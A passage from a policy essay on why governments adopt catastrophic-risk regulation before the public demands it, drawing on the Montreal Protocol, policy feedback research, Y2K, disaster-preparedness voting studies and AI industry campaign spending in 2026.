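The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a simpler account in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He argues that the United States supported the treaty because the benefits to Americans far exceeded the costs. EPA estimated that compliance would cost the country about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Unlike most international agreements, this one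 required cuts that would benefit the United States even if other countries did not make them.

These figures depend heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to the future. At a discount rate of 2% a year, preventing $100 of harm 80 years from now is worth about $20 today. At 6% it is worth less than $1. Sunstein cites the economist Stephen DeCanio, who noted that the administration's choice of a fairly low rate implied some concern for later generations. But the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that the treaty would probably have passed a cost–benefit test at higher rates too. Magraw (2008), writing mainly about climate change, objected more broadly to using cost–benefit analysis to explain or judge such decisions.

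A large national benefit does not explain who acts on it. Americans stood to gain just as much in 1982, when their government was doing nothing. The benefits were spread thinly over millions of people, many not yet born, and Wilson's theory predicts that such people will not organise. Somebody had to calculate the benefit and present it to the president. Litfin stresses the role of officials at EPA and elsewhere, who chose which scientific findings to emphasise and how to present them. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more credit to formal expert assessments, which narrowed the claims opponents could plausibly make. After 1987, panels that included industry engineers also found that companies could replace CFCs faster than governments had expected.

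Benedick emphasised diplomacy. He had an interest in that conclusion, but the treaty's design partly supports him. Its trade rules gave countries a reason to join, and its members had to review the limits regularly as knowledge improved. The Foreign Service Journal (2010), a magazine for American diplomats, calls this flexibility perhaps the treaty's greatest strength. It allowed officials to accept a 50% cut in 1987 without giving up on a full phase-out.

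Sunstein's explanation seems to best explain why the treaty's opponents in the White House lost. But there might have been no treaty to oppose if scientists, campaigners and a few officials had not kept pressing the issue after the public lost interest. A single treaty cannot show how much each cause mattered, since nearly all of them pushed in the same direction after 1986.

### What made ozone easier than other risks

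Officials may find this success hard to repeat, because CFCs were unusually easy to give up. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) points out that CFCs had only a few industrial uses and that the companies making them also sold other chemicals. Fossil fuels, by contrast, are essential to most of the economy, and many large companies sell little else. That difference may also help explain why the ozone treaty passed without a party fight, while climate change later divided the parties.

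People could also act on their own by not buying spray cans, whereas nobody can boycott a pathogen laboratory and few can choose which power station supplies their home. Skin cancer was a familiar danger, so voters could see what was at stake without understanding the chemistry.

Ozone loss is also gradual and measurable, so governments could start with a partial cut, watch the results and tighten the rules. A reactor accident or an escaped virus may give no such warning, and a rule that is too weak may fail all at once. Regular reviews are still worth copying for those dangers, but they would have to rely on near misses and tests instead of measurements of the harm.

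### The ozone layer in 2026

Treaty members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

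The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of recovery because it depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the atmosphere had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

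The ozone layer is nevertheless recovering more slowly than scientists once expected. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that the projected date for ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine to return to their 1980 level moved from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 one. Better calculations account for part of the change, and leaks from old equipment and chemical plants account for some of the rest.

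Many of the plant leaks come from an exemption in the treaty, which does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Governments exempted them because they assumed that very little would escape. Projections have typically assumed losses of 0.5% of production, but *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) estimates them at about 3.6%. If losses continue at that rate, recovery outside the polar regions could be delayed by about seven years. Finding such leaks requires monitoring stations, which many regions lack. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on a $695 million budget to help poorer countries comply over the next three years, but they could not agree on the arrangements for new stations.

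## Whether the public comes to support a law once it is in force

Officials who regulate a danger before the public asks them to may hope that voters will approve of the rule once it is in force. The Montreal Protocol has lasted almost forty years, but its survival is poor evidence that voters come to support such laws, because few of them ever had to think about it.

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the effect of a law on later opinion, interests and politics. The idea goes back at least to E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that new policies create a new politics. Most research since then has been about pensions, health care and other benefits, and only some of it applies to catastrophic-risk regulation.

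### How a law can create its own supporters

In 1993, the political scientist Paul Pierson distinguished between what a policy gives people and what it teaches them. *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* (Hamel, 2025) describes two well-known examples. Andrea Campbell found that Social Security pensions made older Americans more active in politics, especially those with low incomes, for whom the money mattered most. Suzanne Mettler found a similar effect among the poorest veterans who studied under the G.I. Bill after the Second World War. Other veterans became more active because they felt they owed something to a government that had changed their lives.

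A law can also give rise to organisations that defend it. Campbell (2025), in *Policy Feedbacks and Medicaid on Its 60th Anniversary*, explains that a programme turns its recipients into a group that parties and campaigners can mobilise. Parents of disabled children, for example, fought Republican plans to cut Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. People who get nothing from a programme may still come to see it as normal and so approve of it.

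These effects depend on people knowing where a benefit came from. Hamel tested this by comparing two job programmes from the 1930s, both championed by President Roosevelt and the Democrats. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid its workers directly, while the Public Works Administration gave money to private contractors, who did the hiring. Raising a county's Works Progress Administration spending from the 10th to the 90th percentile increased the Democratic vote share by about 1.5 percentage points. Spending through contractors had no detectable effect.

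The figure covers everyone who voted in a county, so the workers themselves may have shifted more. The effect is still small for a programme that employed more than eight million people during the Depression. Safety rules usually work through private companies, as the contractors' programme did, and they do not pay anyone a wage.

### Why demand may fall after a law passes

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, made what looks like the opposite prediction. He argued that when government supplies more of a policy, the public asks for less of it, as a thermostat stops calling for heat once a room is warm enough. Political scientists call this a thermostatic response. His formula is:

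R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the level government supplies, and R is the demand for more.

Suppose the typical voter wants inspectors to visit each chemical plant 12 times a year, and they now visit 4 times. The voter wants 8 more visits. If a new law raises the number to 10, the voter wants only 2 more, although the voter's idea of the right number has not changed. If the law instead requires 15 visits, the voter wants 3 fewer.

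Policy feedback works by changing P*. Suppose inspectors find so many faults in the 10 visits that the voter now wants 14. Demand is then 4, half of what it was before the law, even though the voter wants more inspections than before. Polls can therefore show rising approval of the law and falling support for government doing more. The two theories conflict less than they seem to, and judging a law's popularity requires checking which question the pollster asked.

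Wlezien tested the formula on American opinion about government spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured public demand for more spending by subtracting the share of people who said the country was spending too much from the share who said it was spending too little. When Congress raised the defence budget by 1%, demand for defence spending fell by 2.7 points, other things being equal. A 1% rise in social spending lowered demand for social spending by only 0.18 points.

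His explanation is that people hear much more about the defence budget. People reacted to total social spending, but mostly not to spending on particular programmes such as health or education. The defence result rests on only 15 annual observations, all from the last years of the Cold War, but it makes sense that public reactions would depend on news. Few people know how often anyone inspects a reactor, so a new inspection rule is unlikely to satisfy much public demand or provoke much of a reaction against it.

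### How large feedback effects usually are

*Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen, 2019) collected 578 estimates of how policies affect public opinion and behaviour from 65 published studies. More than half were too small to distinguish from chance. The 94 estimates that could be standardised averaged 0.13, meaning that a difference of one standard deviation in policy went with a difference of 0.13 standard deviations in opinion or behaviour. If support for a law had a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, that would be a difference of 2.6 points.

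Policies affected whether people took part in politics more than they affected people's general political attitudes. When social policies changed attitudes towards social policy, they raised support more often than they lowered it.

The true average may be lower still, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Most of the studies also surveyed people only once, so they could not track how opinion changed as a policy took effect. Larsen left out research on the opinion of the public as a whole, including most work on the thermostat, so his review cannot show which theory is right more often.

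### Stockholm's congestion charge

The best-known case of a public changing its mind is Stockholm's charge for driving into the city centre. The Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce one, but the Green party secured a trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) uses six surveys to track public opinion of the charge, with undecided people left out of the figures.

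| Survey | Would vote for the charge |
|---|---|
| 2004, after the decision to hold a trial | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 34% |
| Spring 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge became permanent | 65% |
| 2011 | 68% |

The trial began in January 2006. Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about 22%, and the queues shrank by much more. In a referendum that September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. The Social Democrats lost power in elections the same day, but their opponents kept the charge and later agreed to increase it.

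Only a small part of the rise in support came from people seeing traffic improve. Support more than tripled even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, and it rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who often paid. People also did not notice how much they had changed. When interviewers asked drivers what they were doing differently, their answers accounted for only about a quarter of the fall in private car trips. Many people later forgot that they had ever opposed the charge.

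Eliasson suggests that people dislike change in either direction, so once the charge was in place, abolishing it felt like a loss. The debate had also shifted away from a broken promise about road tolls and towards the environment. Research by the psychologist Kristin Laurin supports the idea that people come to accept a law once it is in force. She found that San Franciscans became more favourable to a ban on selling plastic water bottles as soon as it took effect, before they could have seen any benefit.

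Politicians may have caused some of the later rise in support. Between 2006 and 2011 every party in Stockholm came to accept the charge, so voters no longer heard any of them attack it. But support had already risen by 19 points during the trial, while the parties were still fighting over the charge, so what parties told voters cannot be the whole explanation.

It also mattered whether the vote came before or after the charge began. According to *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, an article from the European campaign group T&E, Edinburgh held its vote before its charge was due to begin, and a clear majority rejected it. But a period in force does not guarantee public support. Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced a charge in January 2013, and 57% voted against it in an advisory referendum twenty months later. Politicians still kept it because they had already promised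 the revenue to a large package of transport projects.

### Smoking bans

In March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs. A team led by the psychologist Geoffrey Fong interviewed Irish smokers before the ban and again about nine months after it began. Their support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. Support rose less among smokers in Britain, which did not yet have such a law, so a general turn against smoking probably does not explain the Irish result.

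A similar change had followed California's 1998 ban on smoking in bars. Approval among people who went to bars rose from about 60% a few months after the ban began to 73% two and a half years later.

Both smoking bans are a less hopeful precedent for catastrophic-risk regulation than they look, because the public could see their effects right away. The bans protected people from a harm that kills slowly and that nobody can see happening, but customers noticed the clean air on their first visit. They could also see that the pubs were still open and that other people were obeying the rule. Smoke-free bars became normal partly because customers could watch each other comply, whereas the public can't watch anyone comply with a rule about reactor valves.

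### The Affordable Care Act

Laws that the parties keep fighting over gain public support much more slowly. In 2010 Democrats in Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, which subsidised private health insurance, stopped insurers from refusing people who were already ill, and paid states to extend Medicaid to more people. According to *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024), by the health policy research organisation KFF, supporters have outnumbered opponents only since Republicans tried to repeal the law in 2017. In early 2026, 58% of adults viewed it favourably, including 91% of Democrats, while 77% of Republicans viewed it unfavourably.

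Some states extended Medicaid and others refused, so researchers could measure the law's own effect on opinion by comparing how opinion changed in the two groups. Hopkins and Parish found that the extension raised favourable views of the law among low-income adults by 4.4 percentage points. Among a broader group of respondents, Sances and Clinton, in *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections*, found a gain of 1.5 points and a fall of 2.2 points in support for repeal. These effects are small compared with the gap between the parties.

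The threat of repeal may have raised support for the law more than seven years of benefits did. People did not become more approving because they had learned what was in it, since the share who knew that it stopped insurers from refusing people because of their medical history fell from seven in ten in 2010 to 39% in 2024. As in Stockholm, the prospect of losing something seems to have mattered more than a careful judgment of its results.

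Later approval did not fully protect the law either. Before some temporary extra subsidies ran out at the end of 2025, KFF found that 78% of adults, including 59% of Republicans, wanted Congress to extend them. Congress let them expire and, according to KFF (2026), also made large changes to Medicaid that will leave more people uninsured. After that dispute, Republicans' approval of the law fell from 36% to 22% within a few months, according to *A Focus on Affordability*, a summary by HAP, a Pennsylvania hospital association.

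### Carbon tax rebates

Some economists hoped to make carbon taxes popular by sending the money back to households. In 2019 the Canadian government introduced a carbon tax in provinces that lacked an adequate one and returned the revenue as a rebate. About 80% of households got back more than they paid. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues interviewed the same Canadians five times, starting before the tax began. Over 15 months, support in Ontario stayed within two percentage points of its starting level. In Saskatchewan it rose by five points, but only to 32%.

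The government paid the rebate as a credit on income tax returns, and just after it arrived, only 55% of people in Ontario knew they had received it. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group how much their own households had been paid. Support for the tax did not change, and people who saw the true amount became more likely to think the tax cost them more than they got back. This was most common among supporters of the Conservative party, which had campaigned against the tax.

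Switzerland began returning carbon tax revenue in 2008, as a discount on health insurance bills. More than ten years later, 85% of people did not know they were getting the discount. Telling them about it slightly raised support for the existing tax, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not raise support for a higher one.

Canada's government ended the consumer carbon tax in April 2025, although most households had been gaining from it. It kept a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters, which most voters never see.

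### Visible and distant policies

In a 2007 article on American welfare reform, Joe Soss and Sanford Schram proposed explaining such differences by how visible a policy is and how close it comes to people's own lives. The 1996 welfare reform was highly visible, but most Americans had no contact with the system it changed. Some Democrats had expected stricter rules to make voters more generous towards the poor, but Soss and Schram found little sign of this. When a policy is visible but distant, people learn about it mainly from politicians and the news, so their opinions depend less on its results.

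| | Close to people's lives | Distant from most people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to see** | Stockholm's charge, smoking bans | Welfare reform, defence spending |
| **Hard to see** | Carbon rebates in Canada and Switzerland | Reactor inspections, screening of DNA orders |

The largest gains in approval in these cases came from policies in the top left-hand cell. Defence spending belongs in the top right because people heard about it without experiencing it, and they responded to the news by asking for less. Larsen, however, found no evidence that policies people experience personally have larger effects. Few of the studies he reviewed followed people as their contact with a policy changed, so his finding is a reason for caution more than a refutation. The carbon rebates also suggest that personal contact does little if people don't notice it or their party tells them to resent it.

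Most catastrophic-risk rules belong in the bottom right-hand cell. When a rule prevents a disaster, nobody can tell whom it saved. Someone who would have died in a reactor accident doesn't know it, so they can't join a group to defend the rule that prevented the accident. Voters also tend to notice spending on disaster relief more than spending on preparedness.

Even an attentive voter would learn little from years without a disaster. Suppose a rule would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 if it works. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 95% if the rule works (0.995¹⁰) and 82% if it does nothing (0.98¹⁰). A voter who at first thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after ten years without a disaster, put the chance that the rule works at only 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.82)). Companies could complain about the cost of the rule throughout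 those ten years.

### The year-2000 computer bug

The year-2000 bug should have been easier to judge, because everyone knew when it would cause trouble. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. A pension system that worked out the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 00 would get −35. Some failures came early. In the mid-1990s, a Michigan grocer's tills crashed whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000.

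Governments mostly pushed organisations to repair their own systems. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen to coordinate the work. Bank regulators examined every insured bank and ordered some that were behind to catch up. The Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to disclose their progress. Companies were afraid to share what they knew in case they were sued, so in October 1998 Congress passed a law that limited the use of such statements in court. Britain funded a body called Action 2000 to advise businesses. The American government spent more than $8 billion on its own computers, and the Commerce Department put the cost to the whole country at about $100 billion.

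In mid-1998 about half of Americans told Gallup that they expected major problems from the Y2K bug, but by December 1999 fewer than one in ten did. This resembles a thermostatic response, since people worried less as they heard that the repairs were nearly done.

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours. The worst known harm came to light months later in northern England, where a hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

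Within days, commentators were asking whether the money had been wasted, and "Y2K" became a common name for a scare that comes to nothing. Many of the engineers who did the repairs have resented this ever since. Few good polls measured how the public judged the effort, so the extent of the scorn is uncertain, but there was no widespread gratitude.

The sceptics had some evidence, since Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less and also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that many small businesses and schools had ignored the warnings without suffering for it, and that it would have been cheaper to fix minor systems after they failed. Defenders replied that countries which started late relied less on computers and could use repairs that others had already paid for. The work on banks, power companies and hospitals was probably necessary, and some of the rest probably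 was not. Voters had no practical way to tell necessary repairs from needless ones, because the computers worked in both cases.

Nobody had a reason to defend the campaign's reputation afterwards, either. Koskinen's council closed in 2000, and the companies that had sold repairs moved on to other work. Many organisations kept the new software and backup plans, and some found them useful after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but few people connected them with the campaign.

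### Support from companies and agencies

Officials who regulate a technical danger before the public supports doing so therefore cannot count on later approval. When a rule visibly changes daily life, as in Irish pubs, approval may come within a year. For most catastrophic-risk rules, the most likely response is indifference, which is enough to keep a law in force until a determined group attacks it. Publicity about the benefits might help, but the Canadian experiment suggests it can fail or even backfire once the parties have taken sides.

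Companies and agencies are more likely to provide lasting support, because they know what a law does for them. With Medicaid, for example, the federal government at least matches what each state spends, so a state that cuts its own spending by a dollar loses at least a dollar of federal money. Hospitals depend on the payments and fight cuts. Campbell concludes that these pressures on states and hospitals have protected Medicaid more than its effects on voters have. Studies found that joining the programme made people slightly more likely to vote, but the effect disappeared by the next election. This protection has limits, since ten states run by Republicans still refuse to expand the programme, and Congress cut it in 2025.

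A safety rule doesn't distribute federal money, but it can give companies a reason to want it kept. Suppose a rule requires every chemical company to spend $50 million on stronger tanks and then $1 million a year on maintenance. Before the rule passes, all of them have reason to oppose it. Once a company has bought the tanks, repeal would save it only $1 million a year and would let new competitors enter the market without spending the $50 million. The company may well decide that it is better off with the rule. DuPont's change of position on CFCs followed a similar logic, as did the American DNA suppliers' request for a law requiring their rivals to screen orders too.

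This works best when most of the cost comes at the start. If the company had to spend $20 million every year, it would keep wanting repeal. It also works only if the rule lasts long enough for companies to comply, which is more likely with a statute than an executive order.

Companies that defend a rule may also try to control it, as Hopkins warned about DNA screening. An agency can resist them better if it has its own experts, a secure budget and a legal duty to act. It can also collect reports of near misses, which are the closest thing a preventive rule has to visible results. These reports would not make the rule popular, but they would give its defenders better evidence than the absence of a disaster. AI developers that have already paid to comply with state laws face much the same choice as the chemical company with its new tanks.

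## What officials gain or lose at elections by acting early

Companies and agencies can keep a safety rule in place, but an elected official first has to want to pass it. Officials who could persuade voters to support a precaution may still not pursue it if it wins them no votes. The state legislators who wrote to constituents lost no measurable approval, which suggests that officials can take an unpopular position without losing much support. Most of the evidence on the separate question of whether voters reward officials for preventing disasters comes from floods, storms and earthquakes.

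### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending in about 3,100 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so lasting differences between counties could not produce their results.

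When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. One extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending produced no detectable gain, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.1 points for a similar increase.

Voters also ignored relief that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, and rewarded only payments to individuals. The timing of the spending may therefore matter less than whether the money goes directly to individuals. Only 0.4% of preparedness money did, which is too little to show whether voters would reward a precaution that paid them directly.

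This pattern is expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle. To value the later cycles, they reduced the savings by about a third per cycle, to allow for interest and wear on the works, and reached a total of about $15. The single-cycle estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next project would probably save less if the government had already built the best ones. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness. Malhotra later wrote for the website Good Authority that the same incentives helped explain why the United States was so poorly equipped for a pandemic.

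Voters' gratitude for disaster relief also fades. Bechtel and Hainmueller found in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011) that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote by 7 percentage points in the affected areas. A quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none remained in 2009.

Preparedness may win votes if people can see it. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses and leaders on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favourable to Democrats in the counties with these communities than elsewhere. The government had not chosen the communities at random, so something else may explain the difference. George W. Bush's administration still cancelled the programme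 in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people later credited the programme with limiting the damage.

### What people say they want

Election results show what voters reward, which may differ from what they want. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed about 2,900 American adults. When they had to choose between disaster prevention and relief, 69% put prevention first and 20% put relief first. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrusted government also put prevention first.

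These answers seem to reflect real opinions. Before the survey mentioned prevention, 30% of respondents brought it up in their own words, almost as many as brought up relief. Arguments for relief reduced support for putting prevention first only from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about COVID-19, gave similar results.

The researchers also asked people to judge an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some descriptions, the governor raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and in others the governor declined to. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

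To check real behaviour, Gilens and colleagues looked at state ballot measures on disaster preparedness since 1990. In general elections, voters approved nine of the eleven measures that legislatures had put on the ballot (82%), compared with 75% of all measures referred this way. With only eleven cases, the difference amounts to about one measure. Some of the votes also followed a disaster, when concern was unusually high.

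The survey results and the county data can both be right, because the survey told everyone what the governor had done, whereas few real voters hear about a new levee. In Zaller's formula, acceptance is high but reception is low. A ballot measure avoids this problem because voters see the precaution itself on the ballot. A Mexico City programme to help households cope with water shortages may also have avoided it, by reaching people at home. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, by Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, uses the programme to study whether such help wins votes.

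Officials also seem to misread the public. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor found that state legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness, according to The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise their precautions, so voters have less chance to reward them.

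In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short expects no backlash against prevention if the spending is not wasteful, both parties back the project, and officials explain what it is for. A flood wall can often meet those conditions, but a rule on an unfamiliar technology may fail the first two, because people disagree about whether the danger exists and the parties may take opposite sides.

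### Why sensible voters might distrust prevention

Voters who do notice a precaution may have good reasons to doubt it. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model voters who are fully rational but cannot tell whether a politician is honest or whether a disaster is likely. Corrupt politicians in the model like prevention projects because they can profit from the contracts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of governors are corrupt and always build flood walls, while honest governors build them only when they are necessary, which is 10% of the time. Then 71% of the governors who build are corrupt (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)), so voters who see a governor building have good reason to vote for someone else. Honest governors who want to stay in office therefore stop building necessary walls. Voters re-elect these governors even though they know they are getting too little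 protection.

The reasoning is sound, but corruption may not be people's main worry. Respondents in the American survey did not find the risk of misspent money a compelling reason to prefer relief. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) also found no sign that corruption explained opinion in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Hartmann asked people to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament and randomly varied what each had done about a flood and whether it had worked.

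In the experiment, people gave more credit for attempts at relief than for attempts at preparedness. But when they learned that a precaution had worked, they valued it about as much as relief that had worked. They seemed to expect less of precautions. There was some evidence that this could change, because people who saw preparedness succeed repeatedly over six rounds became more willing to reward it. People living beside a river that floods every year might learn the same lesson, but they can't learn it from a disaster that has never happened.

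### When an executive does the popular thing

Voters also judge officials by their choices before anyone knows how those choices will turn out. *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, models this problem. Pandering means choosing the popular policy despite having good reason to think it is wrong. Canes-Wrone's later work showed that presidents mostly publicise popular proposals.

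A governor must decide whether to repair an old dam. Voters think there is a 70% chance it is safe, so leaving it alone is the popular policy. Engineers give the governor a private report. Some governors are experts who always learn the truth from such a report, and the rest get it right 80% of the time. Voters think this governor is equally likely to be either kind. They will re-elect the governor if he or she seems more likely than the challenger to be an expert.

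The governor is not an expert, and the report describes the dam as dangerous. If 30% of dams are dangerous and such reports are correct 80% of the time, the chance that this dam is dangerous is about 63% (0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2)), so repairing it is probably right.

Voters, however, see only the decision. If all governors followed their reports, experts would order repairs 30% of the time and the others 38% of the time, because the others also raise false alarms. Ordering repairs therefore lowers voters' estimate of the chance that the governor is an expert from 50% to 44%, while leaving the dam alone raises it to 53%. If voters learned the truth before the election, their estimate would rise to 56% for a governor who was right and fall to zero for one who was wrong, since experts never misjudge the dam.

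If voters rate the challenger at 50%, a governor who repairs the dam wins only if voters learn that it was dangerous, while a governor who leaves it alone wins unless they learn this. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) describes this as an "asymmetric burden of proof". Suppose there is a 63% chance that the dam is dangerous. If voters have a 90% chance of learning the truth in time, the governor has a 57% chance of re-election after repairing the dam (0.9 × 0.63) and a 43% chance after leaving it alone. If voters have only a 20% chance of learning the truth, the figures are 13% and 87%.

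The governor's standing matters too. The table gives the chance of re-election when voters have a 20% chance of learning the truth.

| Voters' estimate that the challenger is an expert | Governor repairs the dam | Governor leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 87% |
| 50% | 13% | 87% |
| 54% | 13% | 7% |

A governor with a weak challenger will win reelection unless the decision turns out to be wrong, so following the engineers is safest. A governor who is behind can win only if the decision turns out to be right, and should also follow them. Pandering to voters helps only in a close race. Similarly, Canes-Wrone and Shotts found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise's *Presidential responsiveness in election year politics*.

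Not every governor would pander, even in a close race. If only experts ordered repairs, ordering them would prove that the governor was an expert and would win votes, so other governors would start ordering them too. Governors may also care about the people living below the dam.

### When the feared event is rare

Voters are very unlikely to learn the truth about a catastrophic risk before an election. Suppose a dangerous dam has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the governor leaves it alone, the chance that it fails during a four-year term is about 4% (1 − 0.99⁴). If the governor repairs it, the dam stands, and voters may never find out whether it needed the work. In the close race, the governor who leaves the dam alone now wins about 39 times in 40, while the one who repairs it has almost no chance of being proved right before the election.

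Real elections depend on many issues besides one dam, so the actual penalty would be much smaller. The modeled penalty also depends on voters noticing the decision, and on most technical subjects they don't, so officials face neither a penalty nor a reward. Early action on rare dangers is therefore likely to come mostly from officials who get little public attention, hold safe seats, or are about to retire.

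Officials can also face the opposite temptation when voters cannot see a policy's results. Canes-Wrone and her colleagues showed that an executive can sometimes gain by choosing a policy that is both unpopular and wrong. The governor with the weak challenger could be in this position. Even if the engineers report that the dam is safe, leaving it alone carries a tiny risk of a failure that would end the governor's career, whereas nobody can show that a repair was unnecessary. Critics of precautionary rules therefore have some reason to suspect the rules' sponsors of posing as far-sighted.

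Both problems shrink if voters can learn about a danger without living through it. If an independent inspector published the dam's condition before the election, the report would help a governor who had ordered a necessary repair and embarrass one who had ordered an unnecessary repair.

### Avoiding blame

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver gave a broader reason for caution in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit or making the good policy they often want, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. If people who lose $100 are twice as likely to change their vote as people who gain $100, a rule has to help two voters for each one it hurts to avoid losing votes overall. Precautions are even less likely to win votes, because the people they save don't know they have benefited,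 while the companies that pay for them know what they have lost.

According to Weaver, politicians can protect themselves by keeping a subject off the agenda, handing the decision to someone else, or acting together so that opponents cannot single anyone out. In 1983 party leaders used a bipartisan commission to agree on unpopular changes to Social Security, including a delay in cost-of-living increases and a tax on some recipients' benefits. An official who wants a costly safety rule could use the same methods by having an expert agency set the details and finding sponsors in both parties before announcing anything.

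Fear of blame can also push officials to act. A governor whom engineers have warned in writing about a dam will find it hard to plead ignorance if it breaks. This fear is strongest after a famous disaster, because the public would blame an official who allowed a second one. The U.S. government invested heavily in airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Healy and Malhotra think it may have invested too much. Officials have less to fear before a first disaster, because it will probably happen after they have left office.

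### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors gave sponsors of AI laws a more immediate reason to worry. In August 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws.

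Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Much of its money also came from the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of that network. The campaign was therefore partly a fight among AI companies, whose executives and investors disagree about how much regulation they want.

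Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. On June 23, 2026, the day of the Democratic primary, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) drew attention to the scale of the industry's campaign against him. Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026).

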